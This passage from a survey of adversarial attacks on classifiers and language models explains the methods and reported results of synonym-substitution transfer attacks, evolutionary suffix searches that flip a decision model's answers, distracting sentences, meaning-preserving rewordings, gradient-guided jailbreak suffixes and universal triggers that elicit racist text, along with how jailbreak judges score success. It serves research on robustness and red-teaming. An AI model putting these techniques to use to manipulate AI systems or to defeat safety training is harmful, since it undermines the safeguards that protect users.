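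Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much each word in the prompt influenced the answer. In one case, a typo changed "Determine" to "Qetermine" in the instruction. The misspelled word then had most of the influence, and "awful", the word in the review that should have determined the answer, had less. In a separate survey, at least 85% of people found the altered instructions acceptable, which is a looser standard than judging that they still specify the same task.

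### Successive versions of the same models

Developers have since replaced the models in these early tests several times. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended) tested successive models on altered instructions from PromptBench and altered texts from AdvGLUE. These included ten GPT versions, from the June 2023 GPT-3.5 to the November 2024 GPT-4o, and several generations of Meta's and Alibaba's open models, Llama and Qwen, up to Llama 3 and Qwen3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better overall than GPT-3.5. Within each family, though, neither newer versions nor larger models were consistently more robust.

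Part of this result reflects the format of the replies. On film reviews, the GPT-3.5 version of November 2023 scored 18.9% with no attack, while the versions before and after it scored 87.4% and 74.2%. Random guessing between the two labels would score 50%. Liu, Cong and colleagues checked the replies and found that this version often ignored the required format. When they altered the instruction, its score fell to 3.8%, and the other two versions fell to 55.6% and 43.0%. Similar problems affected some Llama and Qwen results, because those models split a label such as "not_entailment" into several tokens or expressed the right answer in other words.

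In other cases, the newer version was worse at the task. The researchers gave four GPT-4 versions three solved examples of sentence inference and then tested them on new sentence pairs. The oldest version scored 87.1% with the original instruction and 87.7% with the altered one. The newest scored 68.5% and 65.2%, so most of the gap was there before any attack.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate under three automated attacks that seek harmful answers rose from 14–17% to 44–91%, but its accuracy in the film-review test fell from 83.8% to 52.2%. This is only one model and one training set, but it shows that a model can become much better at refusing while becoming worse at assigning labels.

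### SEP-Attack: from small classifiers to language models

AdvGLUE is a fixed collection from 2021. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made new adversarial examples for 500 texts from each dataset and tested them on both old and newer models. Its method generates the examples without querying the target model, using four small surrogate models instead: two relatives of BERT (RoBERTa and ALBERT), a recurrent network and a convolutional network.

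1. **Weight the surrogates.** An attacker cannot know which surrogate most resembles the target. The program therefore draws many random sets of weights for the four models and picks four sets that differ strongly from one another. To do this, it looks for weight vectors that span a large volume, which it measures by the determinant of the matrix of their dot products.
2. **Score the text.** For a weight vector $w$ and the correct label $y$, the surrogates' joint confidence in a text $x$ is
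$$\delta(x,y,w)=\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n\Big(p_n(y\mid x)-\max_{y'\neq y}p_n(y'\mid x)\Big).$$
Each bracket is the lead of the correct label over its closest rival in surrogate $n$, and is negative once that surrogate is wrong.
3. **Change too much.** The program deletes each word in turn to find the important ones. Then it replaces words with whichever synonym lowers $\delta$ most, and continues until the text has reached a distance of 0.20 from the original. The final limit is 0.15.
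4. **Restore words.** It puts original words back one at a time, always choosing the one whose return leaves $\delta$ lowest, until the text is within the limit. Steps 3 and 4 run ten times for each weight vector.
5. **Choose ten texts.** For each candidate, the program exchanges a few of the altered words for close synonyms and averages $\delta$ over the resulting neighbours. It keeps the ten candidates whose neighbours have the lowest average.

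Steps 3 and 4 address a weakness of TextFooler, which ranks the words once and never changes a replacement after making it. Step 5 uses an idea from image attacks. A text that fools the surrogates in only one exact wording probably exploits a peculiarity of those surrogates, but if close variants fool them too, another model is more likely to make the same mistake.

An attack on a text that the target originally classified correctly counts as a success if the target misclassifies at least one of the ten versions. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared their method with two older ones, also with ten attempts per text. One runs TextFooler against a group of surrogates, and the other applies replacement rules like those Yuan and colleagues derived.

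| Target | News: TextFooler | News: rules | News: SEP-Attack | Yelp: TextFooler | Yelp: rules | Yelp: SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.7% | 22.4% | 58.8% | 27.5% | 42.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.3% | 18.8% | 38.7% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 20.4% | 41.6% | 16.8% | 22.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8% | 15.6% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% |

SEP-Attack succeeded against the language models 55% to 78% as often as it did against BERT. This is direct evidence that adversarial examples can transfer from small classifiers to generative models when the two share a task. GPT-3.5 classified 95.0% of the original Yelp reviews correctly. The attack succeeded on 64.4% of those, leaving only about 34% of all the reviews that GPT-3.5 classified correctly in all ten versions. On 100 Yelp reviews, the attack also succeeded against commercial sentiment-analysis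 services, in 64.1% of cases for Alibaba's and 75.3% for Google's.

Letting the program overshoot seems to matter more than the choice of weights. On news texts with BERT as the target, the success rate was 50.2% when the program could go only to a distance of 0.175 before restoring words, and 58.8% when it could go to 0.20. Replacing the chosen weights with random ones lowered the success rate by 1.5 points, and skipping the selection in step 5 lowered it by 0.4.

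These rates allow an attacker up to ten attempts, so a single altered text would succeed less often. They may also count some reasonable answers as errors, because the definition of success doesn't check whether the altered text still means the same thing to a human reader. This could matter more for Yelp reviews, where a few adjectives can determine the sentiment, than for news articles, where many words indicate the topic.

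The language models are also old. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 date from 2023 or earlier and Llama-3-8B from 2024, and all three are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) had language models write the perturbations and tested them in four classification tasks on two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which also date from 2024.

### A word search against Jev

A more recent target is Jev, a language model that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. It returns decisions instead of text. A developer supplies a question with a list of possible answers, an application adds the document, and Jev gives a probability for each answer in about 0.3 seconds. Jev can therefore handle many tasks, as a chat assistant can, but its output is like a classifier's.

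In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) first tried fixed prompt injections, which are instructions placed inside the document to override the developer's question. Some asked for the wrong answer, and others imitated the end of the document followed by a forged answer from Jev. On a task about the content of emails, the researchers compared each altered email with a clean copy and with harmless control texts. No injection turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 10,240 of these paired tests. Five of the strategies also failed on every other dataset.

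They then ran an evolutionary search, of the same general type as the genetic attacks on classifiers. The search adds a suffix of at most 32 tokens to the document and measures the probability of the wrong answer, which is always "no" here. In each round it makes 64 new suffixes by substituting, inserting, deleting or rearranging words, and keeps the 16 best found so far. The words come mainly from a list of about 110 that excludes anything related to the question. When the question is whether a news text is about sport, for example, the suffix cannot contain "team" or "league". The search avoids the main objection to synonym attacks because the document stays intact, so the correct answer should not change.

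With up to 2,000 queries per document, the search flipped 58 of 180 (32%) correct and confident answers across nine public datasets. Jev's probabilities vary slightly when someone repeats the same request, so a flip counted only if at least two of three further queries confirmed it. On one email, a seven-token suffix changed Jev's answer from "yes" with a probability of 0.99 to "no" with a probability of 0.77. A full search takes about two minutes and costs around ten cents.

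To find a suffix that works on many documents, the researchers replaced the score for one document with an average over ten:

$$F(s)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p(\text{no}\mid q,\, d_i \oplus s),$$

where $d_i \oplus s$ is document $d_i$ with suffix $s$ at the end. They searched for one suffix per dataset and added it to documents that had played no part in the search. It flipped 114 of 264, or 43%, with results for single datasets ranging from 10% to 67%. A neutral note in the same place flipped none. It may seem odd that a universal suffix should do better than one tailored to each document. But the universal search could test 5,000 suffixes on ten documents each, up to 50,000 queries in all, which is 25 times the budget of an individual search.

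The suffixes also worked across tasks. Liu, Wang and Xiao applied each one to the eight other datasets, which all ask different questions, and on average it flipped 18% of the documents. One suffix, which the search had found on full scientific papers with a question about computer science, flipped between 90% and 100% of the documents in five other datasets, including news texts and patents. The suffixes contain no words about the subject, so associations between particular words and labels in one set of training data, which the replacement rules for film reviews in the previous section exploited, do not explain their success. Most suffixes are phrased as questions about the answer, and none contains a command. When the researchers changed the suffixes' wording or word order, the variants flipped at most 4% of documents.

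The failed injections and the successful search used the same model and the same kind of access to the document. But the search also got feedback by reading Jev's probabilities after every attempt, as TextFooler does with a review classifier. A test with fixed attack texts can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

### Irrelevant sentences and reworded questions

Mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions also have right answers, but a model usually has to write more than a label to reach them. Many recent models write out intermediate steps first, and one might expect this to protect them from small changes in wording.

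Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added a short, irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems, much as Jia and Liang had added distracting sentences to paragraphs in 2017. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o proposed the sentences, the researchers tried them on the cheaper DeepSeek V3, and a third model judged the answers. They then tested the most effective sentences on stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that these sentences raised the likelihood of a wrong answer by more than 300%. A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled that likelihood.

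These are relative increases, so their importance depends on the original error rate. A 300% increase could take the error rate from 1% to 4%, or from 10% to 40%. The result still shows that a trigger can transfer from a model that answers directly to one that reasons first. The added sentence doesn't change the problem, so the correct answer stays the same.

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, reworded the question itself. They wanted rewrites that a real user might type, and set the problem up as

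$$\max_{x}\; \log p(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{such that } x \text{ is equivalent to } x_0,$$

where $x_0$ is the original multiple-choice question and $y^*$ is the letter of the most likely wrong answer. One language model proposes rewrites. The program keeps those that make the wrong letter more probable than the best rewrite so far. A second, stronger language model then checks that each of these implies the original and is implied by it, adds and omits nothing essential, and has the same correct answer. The survivors are the starting points for the next round. This is the old word-substitution search with whole sentences in place of words and a language model in place of the similarity threshold.

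The researchers used 347 questions for which every target model gave the correct letter the highest probability. An attack succeeded if, in at least one of 30 attempts, the model chose a wrong letter and then gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 judged false or unfaithful to the question.

| Target | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
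| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The middle column shows how much the 30 attempts contribute. Even without an attack, a model that goes wrong on 3% of independent attempts has about a 60% chance of going wrong at least once in 30 attempts. The rewording accounts for the difference between the columns, which is 18 to 32 percentage points. For GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, the original questions had a success rate below 10% in most subjects, and the rewrites added at least 20 points in most of them. Successful rewrites tended to be longer than the originals and to use more varied vocabulary.

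Here too, the rewrites may not have kept the original meaning. The checker approved all of them, but when two people reviewed a sample, one agreed with 77% of its approvals and the other with 68%. Some of the wrong answers may therefore be responses to a question whose meaning had changed.

Liang and colleagues also tried the gradient-guided suffix search that Zou and colleagues had used against refusals. It succeeded between 0.6% and 9.9% of the time, which was worse than leaving the question unchanged. The meaningless starting suffix made the chosen wrong letter much less likely, and the search never brought its probability back up to the original level.

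The objective in SECA specifies only an answer letter, not the explanation that follows. To see what a model would write after a wrong letter, the researchers supplied the reworded question with that letter and let the model write the explanation. Most of the faulty explanations contained factual errors. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts the method to open-ended answers, which have no letter to target. Its fully black-box version keeps the rewrites and the equivalence check, and selects the rewrite whose answer gets the highest hallucination score from a judge model, so it does not target a particular false answer.

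## How changing a label differs from steering an answer

A film review has a correct label, so anyone can check whether an attack on a review classifier has worked. When an attacker tries to make a chat assistant answer a request it should decline, many different answers would count as success, and somebody has to read the answer to tell whether the attack worked. The two goals differ in four ways.

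| | Changing a classifier's label | Overcoming a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any wrong label, or one chosen wrong label | Text that does what the request asks |
| Constraint | The altered input must keep its meaning | Any input, as long as the attacker can use the answer |
| Feedback | One probability per query | A long answer, or the probability of some stand-in text |
| Test of success | The label is wrong | A person or program judges the answer harmful |

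### One threshold and ten tokens

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.60. To flip the label, an attacker must bring that probability below 0.50. Such classifiers usually compute a score on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then convert it into a probability. A probability of 0.60 corresponds to log-odds of 0.41 and a probability of 0.50 to zero, so lowering the score by just over 0.41 flips the label.

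Now suppose the attacker wants a generative model to write one particular ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.5. The probabilities of the ten tokens multiply, so their geometric mean has to be

$$0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.93.$$

One improbable token can make a whole sentence improbable. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.01, the sentence has a probability of about 0.009. An aligned model may also start much further from the goal than the classifier did. If the sentence's first token has a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.93 takes a log-odds shift of about 9.5, more than twenty times the shift that flipped the label. Later tokens usually need a smaller shift, because the first words often make the rest of the sentence easy to predict.

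Under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely token, a ten-token target sentence appears only if each of its tokens ranks first at its position. A token can rank first with a probability of 0.3 if every other token is less likely, so greedy decoding can produce a sentence whose overall probability is well below 0.5.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, treats a language model as a classifier whose labels are all the possible continuations. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^t$ continuations of length $t$. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about $10^{47}$ labels, whereas a standard image benchmark has 1,000. Fort hypothesizes that an attack's success depends on how much of the input the attacker controls compared with how much of the output they want to determine. In a small, 70-million-parameter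 model, an attacker had to swap about eight input tokens to control each output token.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, got a far better ratio from a text-completion version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their search used the probabilities that OpenAI's service returned at the time. With 20-token prompts, it produced the exact target text for 97.9% of targets of up to 20 tokens, but success fell steeply for longer ones. When the researchers retried the 39 longer targets that had failed, using 40-token prompts, all of them succeeded. The search did well partly because it began from a prompt that repeated the target, which already worked for 28% of the targets. When the researchers started from random tokens instead, only two of the first 20 targets succeeded.

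### Keeping the meaning

A flipped label counts as an error because the altered text still means what the original meant. The need to preserve meaning also makes refusals harder to attack. If a model declines a request for fake customer reviews of a restaurant, it has the same reason to decline when "fake" is replaced with "bogus". Changing the request to ask for advice on earning good reviews would get an answer, but not one the attacker wanted.

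Loose synonyms can therefore help an attack on a classifier but hurt an attack on a generative model. Swapping "mediocre" for "average" still counts as a success against a classifier if the label changes. But if the meaning of a request for forbidden text changes, the attacker gets an answer to a different question. Zou and colleagues noticed a similar risk when choosing a target for their search. A search that aimed only to make the model begin with "Sure" could succeed by finding an input that cancelled the request and asked for a joke.

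Wording still matters to some extent, since refusal training evidently doesn't work equally well on all wordings of a request. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed against GPT-3.5, one team member spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each failed request. Nearly all of the rephrased requests then succeeded, often after a change as slight as asking for a "tutorial" instead of "instructions". But a person chose the words, and the suffix attack was already in place, so this doesn't show that an automatic synonym search would do as well by itself.

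*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why work on image classifiers limited how far an attacker could change the input. If an attacker swaps a picture of a cat for one of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog", so researchers allowed only small changes, for example at most 8/255 of each pixel's range. But a chat assistant should never produce certain text, whatever the input, so an attacker can leave the request untouched and add anything to it.

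This freedom makes the search space much larger. The invented film review used to explain TextFooler had five content words. With up to 50 substitutes for each, there are 51⁵, or about 345 million, possible versions, and the program's filters would reject most of them. A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ versions. A working attack is more likely to exist in the larger space, but it may be harder to find. Some attacks also become trivial when the input has no limits. For example, Rando and colleagues describe asking a model to repeat harmful text supplied by the attacker, which reveals no new weakness.

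### What the attacker can measure

TextFooler's search follows the probability of the correct label. For a chat assistant, the corresponding number would be the total probability of all the answers that the attacker would accept. If $C$ is the set of those answers, it is

$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid x).$$

This total can be large even if each answer is improbable. A thousand acceptable answers with a probability of 0.0005 each add up to 0.5. But the attacker can't compute the sum, because nobody can list every acceptable answer. They can estimate it by having the model write some answers and getting those judged, but each attempt takes a full answer. If two slightly different prompts produce only refusals, the attacker doesn't learn which one came closer to working.

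Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem when they defined their goal formally. An input $X$ succeeds if a test for toxic words, applied to the model's output, returns true. If the software picks tokens at random, the condition becomes

$$\Pr[\text{isToxic}(\text{Gen}(X))] > \varepsilon$$

for some chosen probability $\varepsilon$. To optimize this directly, the researchers would have had to generate the whole answer and then compute gradients back through one run of the model per token. They instead raised the probability of a fixed harmful opening, which takes a single run. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target and decided against it. Such a target would single out one answer where many would do, possibly including some that the model was more likely to give, and it would fit only one request. They too settled on a fixed opening, the affirmative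 prefix.

A search for text that makes a chosen opening likely can succeed even though the rest of the answer is useless. It may also overlook cases where the model might comply in different words. Attacks on classifiers avoid both problems because a classifier's probability directly determines the label.

### Three levels of control

Making a language model's answers worse is the easiest attack. The altered instructions in PromptRobust did this, as did the irrelevant remarks about cats and the texts made to fool BERT that researchers gave to ChatGPT. Any mistake counts as a success, as in an untargeted attack on a classifier. Getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, which is the goal of most work on jailbreaks, is harder because most ways of disturbing the model leave the refusal in place or produce nonsense. Forcing a model to produce exact words is usually harder still,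 because only one output counts as a success.

Zou and colleagues tested the two harder levels on the same models. For exact words, they used target strings of 3 to 44 tokens, 16 on average, and counted only a perfect match as a success. For refusals, they counted any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful instruction. The table compares their search method with AutoPrompt, an older one, on 100 cases of each kind.

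| Target model | Search method | Exact words | Any compliant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% |
| Vicuna-7B | Zou and colleagues | 88% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Zou and colleagues | 57% | 56% |

In three of the four rows, exact words were somewhat or much harder to get. The last row is an exception, perhaps because the attacker had more freedom in the test for exact words. There, the attacker could choose the entire user message, whereas in the refusal test the attacker could only add a suffix to the harmful instruction.

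Hayase and colleagues tested the gap more directly by using AutoDAN, a jailbreak method based on genetic search, to try to make a Vicuna model produce exact strings. It succeeded on one of 574 strings in one mode and on none in the other. AutoDAN normally counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, which is a much looser test.

Studies of these attacks can seem to contradict each other when they concern different levels. Hayase and colleagues write that transferred examples can't force a chosen harmful string, and in their tests such examples never did. They accept Zou and colleagues' finding that transferred suffixes got GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests, but call that result untargeted because the attacker doesn't choose the words. In much of the jailbreak literature, by contrast, the harmful request itself is the target. Carlini and colleagues' test falls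 between the two harder levels because it required a chosen toxic phrase but allowed it anywhere in the output.

### Judging an open-ended answer

A program can check whether a review classifier has failed by comparing two labels. The simplest equivalent for a chat assistant is a substring test, which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without them as a successful attack. The test takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but an answer can lack an apology and still be empty, incoherent or off topic.

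Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automatic tests with human ratings of how far each of 1,361 answers helped with a forbidden request, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the substring test scored the answers 0.48 higher than people did. Its ranking of jailbreak methods against GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to put the less effective methods first.

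Their own test, StrongREJECT, has a language model judge whether the answer is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores zero, as does a willing answer with no useful content. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. On average, StrongREJECT's scores were within about 0.01 of the human ratings, as were those of a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench.

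Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of test can change a result. They ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and judged the answers in three ways. One was a substring test. Another was a classifier trained on people's preferences for helpful and harmless answers. For the third, a Qwen3 model followed StrongREJECT's instructions. These are the average success rates for four of the attacks and for the unaltered requests:

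| Attack | Substring test | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Suffix search of Zou and colleagues | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two tests and the least successful by the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without using a refusal phrase or giving any help.

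Substring tests can also miss successful attacks. Against Vicuna, the Qwen3 judge counted persuasive rewording as successful for all 50 requests, while the substring test counted 46. For the other four requests, every answer must have contained a refusal phrase, although the judge rated at least one answer to each as useful. But Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their judge against human labels, so the table shows that the tests disagree, not which is right in each case.

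Two other studies did use human labels and reached very different conclusions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automatic judges on the same data. On 400 answers that included refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with people 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges, including HarmBench, performed only slightly better than chance on average.

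The difference comes largely from the choice of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels, but only for answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. It then selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for its main comparison. These choices removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right and left many harmless answers that look harmful. The human labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, whereas StrongREJECT gives credit for useful content.

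Even so, those difficult answers matter in practice, because some attacks generate many answers and stop when a judge marks one as harmful. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack called Best-of-N, which randomly changes the characters of a request and can make up to 10,000 attempts. Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate in one comparison of attacks, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people had confirmed.

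A high rate of agreement with human labels can hide this problem. Mu's second set contains 330 answers, none with an explicit refusal, and people labelled only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. Labelling every answer a failure would therefore be right 78% of the time. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it labelled successful were not.

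### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks has become harder since it moved from classifiers to language models. Success is harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker's input has no natural limit. Attacks and defences are also harder to construct. Automatic searches outperformed people at finding the worst possible input for a classifier, but the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. A defender can sometimes prove that no change below a given size will alter a classifier's label. No comparable proof is possible for a language model without a limit on the input or a formal description of the forbidden output.

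Results are also harder to evaluate. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the one grading them may score almost perfectly, because both models miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses every request scores perfectly on most safety tests but is useless, so researchers must measure helpfulness too, across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat.

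Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to real ones. They could still study a restricted problem, such as jailbreaks limited to adding a fixed-length prefix, but have mostly chosen to study attackers without such limits. Another objection is that refusal should be easier than classification. An image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while an assistant only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the assistant must never output. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack, but Rando and colleagues answer that this may be progress against typical attacks and not against the worst ones.

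Their argument applies best to attacks that aim for harmful content in general. Checking whether a model has written an exact string is as easy as checking whether a classifier has returned the wrong label, and the tasks in the previous section also had correct answers. The difficulty of checking therefore depends more on the attack's goal than on the kind of model. Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems for research that aims at scientific understanding, but accept vaguer ones for demonstrating real security risks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly calls for standard benchmarks and public leaderboards, arguing that robustness against attackers is hard to measure partly because alignment itself is.

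### A difference of degree

Refusing or complying is a choice between two options. If $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, then $J(\text{Gen}(x))$ assigns one of two labels to every prompt $x$, as a spam filter does to every email. Later work found evidence inside language models that refusal behaves like a classifier's decision.

Seen this way, an attack on refusal needs the same kind of shift as an attack on an uncertain review classifier, but a larger one. Suppose compliant openings have a total probability of 0.001 and refusals account for the rest. Raising compliance to 0.5 takes a log-odds shift of 6.9, about 17 times the 0.41 in the first example. Any compliant opening will do, so the attacker doesn't have to meet the ten separate conditions for producing a specific ten-token sentence.

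The attacker may not even need to reach 0.5, because when the software picks tokens at random, repeated attempts can turn a small chance of a compliant answer into a likely success. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any attack and at an ordinary randomness setting. The Qwen3 judge had found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 it found at least one for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at 42%. In contrast, a classifier that returns the most probable label gives the same answer to the same input every time.

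The two-way description covers only whether the model answers. Souly and colleagues tested the quality of the answers separately by applying 37 jailbreak methods to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The methods that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions, which it had no reason to refuse. Unlike an attack on a classifier, which succeeds once the label changes, a jailbreak can overcome a refusal and still leave the attacker with a useless answer.

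## Early attacks on text generation and why they failed on chat models

Between 2018 and early 2023, researchers attacked language models that continued a text, translated, summarized or replied in a dialogue. None of these models had learned to refuse requests. Many of the attacks worked, but some attackers could choose the whole input and others only a few words of it, and success could mean anything from an offensive tone to an exact sentence in the output. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two of the strongest methods on a chat model with safety training, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time.

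### Universal triggers on GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues controlled six tokens at the start of GPT-2's input. The user's own words came next, and GPT-2 continued from there. The researchers wanted racist output whatever the user wrote. They didn't aim for one fixed text, because a good language model continues the user's sentence grammatically and so can't produce the same words after every input. Instead, they collected a set $Y$ of example statements and searched for a trigger $t$ that minimized

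$$\sum_{y \in Y} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid t, u, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\big),$$

averaged over user inputs $u$. Each term falls as the next token of an example statement becomes more probable. Thirty handwritten statements worked about as well as a collection of tweets, even when the search left out $u$ altogether.

The search starts from a neutral trigger, such as one repeated common word. At each step it averages the gradient over a batch of examples, uses HotFlip's estimate to list promising replacements for each token, and keeps the sequences with the lowest loss. The researchers then read 100 of GPT-2's continuations and found an explicitly racist statement in 63% of them. When the input was only the trigger's last word, the name of a racial group, 2% of samples contained such a statement. With the complete trigger, so did 58% of samples from a GPT-2 model about three times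 as large.

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) found that the same trigger worked on OPT-350M, another open model. When they tried all 24 orders of its four words, only six produced coherent racist text, and five of those six ended with the original last word. They suggest that a trigger acts like a condensed version of the text it was optimized to produce. In GPT-2's final layer, the trigger's average vector was close to those of racist statements and further from those of positive sentences about racial groups.

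Triggers meant to promote the flat-Earth theory or oppose vaccination were less consistent. They were close to sentences on both sides of the argument, and the model's continuations sometimes took the opposite side from the one intended. Such triggers may therefore control the subject more reliably than the opinion. That can be enough to get offensive text from a model that only continues its input, but an aligned model can stay on the subject and still refuse.

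### Translation, summaries and dialogue

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) stayed closer to the attacks on classifiers. It changed a few words of a given text to alter a model's summary or German translation of it. One version of the attack counted as successful if every position in the output held a different word from before. It succeeded on 84% to 86% of news texts by changing two or three words on average. However, an output could pass this test with much the same words shifted along by one place.

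In a harder version, one or more randomly chosen keywords all had to appear somewhere in the output. For a single keyword $k$, the loss was

$$\min_{t}\; \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\},$$

where $z_t^{(y)}$ is the model's score for word $y$ at output position $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the lead that the keyword should have over its closest rival. The minimum over $t$ means that the search can work on whichever position is easiest. In translation, the attack succeeded on every sentence with one keyword, on 91.0% with two and on 69.6% with three. With three keywords it changed 5.3 words on average, in sentences that averaged only 11.5.

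Such changes rarely preserve the meaning. In a news text about North Korea entering a winter of food shortages, the attack replaced "korea" with "detectives" and "entering" with "apprehended". The new summary contained the keywords "police arrest", which is a fairly reasonable response to the altered text. Cheng and colleagues reported that a sentiment classifier's output changed for only 2.2% of 500 altered sentences, but a sentence's subject can change completely without affecting its sentiment.

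He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, let the attacker choose the whole message, up to 15 words, and tested whether any message could make a dialogue model reply maliciously. They trained models on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, recorded telephone conversations and film subtitles. Their list of 1,000 unacceptable replies included insults, threats and refusals to help, although developers later trained chat assistants to refuse some requests.

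Their search went through the message one word at a time. At each position, it used the gradient to pick 100 candidate words, tested each in the model and kept the best. When the software always chose the most likely next word, the search never produced any of the listed replies from the models trained on support chats or telephone calls. It produced 3.0% and 6.6% of them from two models trained on film subtitles, which contain many such sentences.

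To check whether the search itself was to blame, He and Glass also ran it on 500 ordinary replies that the Ubuntu models had already given to real messages, so an input that produced each reply certainly existed. The search found one for 65% of the replies with one model design and 82.8% with the other. Its complete failure on malicious replies was therefore probably due in large part to the models. Carlini and colleagues later used the same kind of check on newer attacks and came to the opposite conclusion, that the attacks were largely to blame.

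Under a looser definition, a malicious reply counted as a success if its average log-probability per word was at least as high as that of real replies in the test data. The success rate on the Ubuntu models then rose from zero to between 54% and 58%. For one of these models, the threshold corresponds to a probability of about 0.019 per word. A five-word reply could pass with a probability of

$$0.019^5 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-9},$$

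or about one in 400 million. The definition tests whether a malicious reply is as probable as a typical real one, but a user would almost never see either of those exact sentences.

### ARCA and GBDA

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). The attacker controls the entire prompt and succeeds only if the model continues it with an exact target text when the software always picks the most likely token. In one harmless example, GPT-2 completed the prompt "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", a former governor of the state.

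Coordinate ascent means improving one token at a time while the others stay fixed. Suppose the search wants a better token for position $i$ of a prompt $x$ with $m$ tokens, and the target output is $o$. Testing every token in GPT-2's vocabulary would take about 50,000 runs of the model. ARCA first ranks all tokens $v$ by an estimate,

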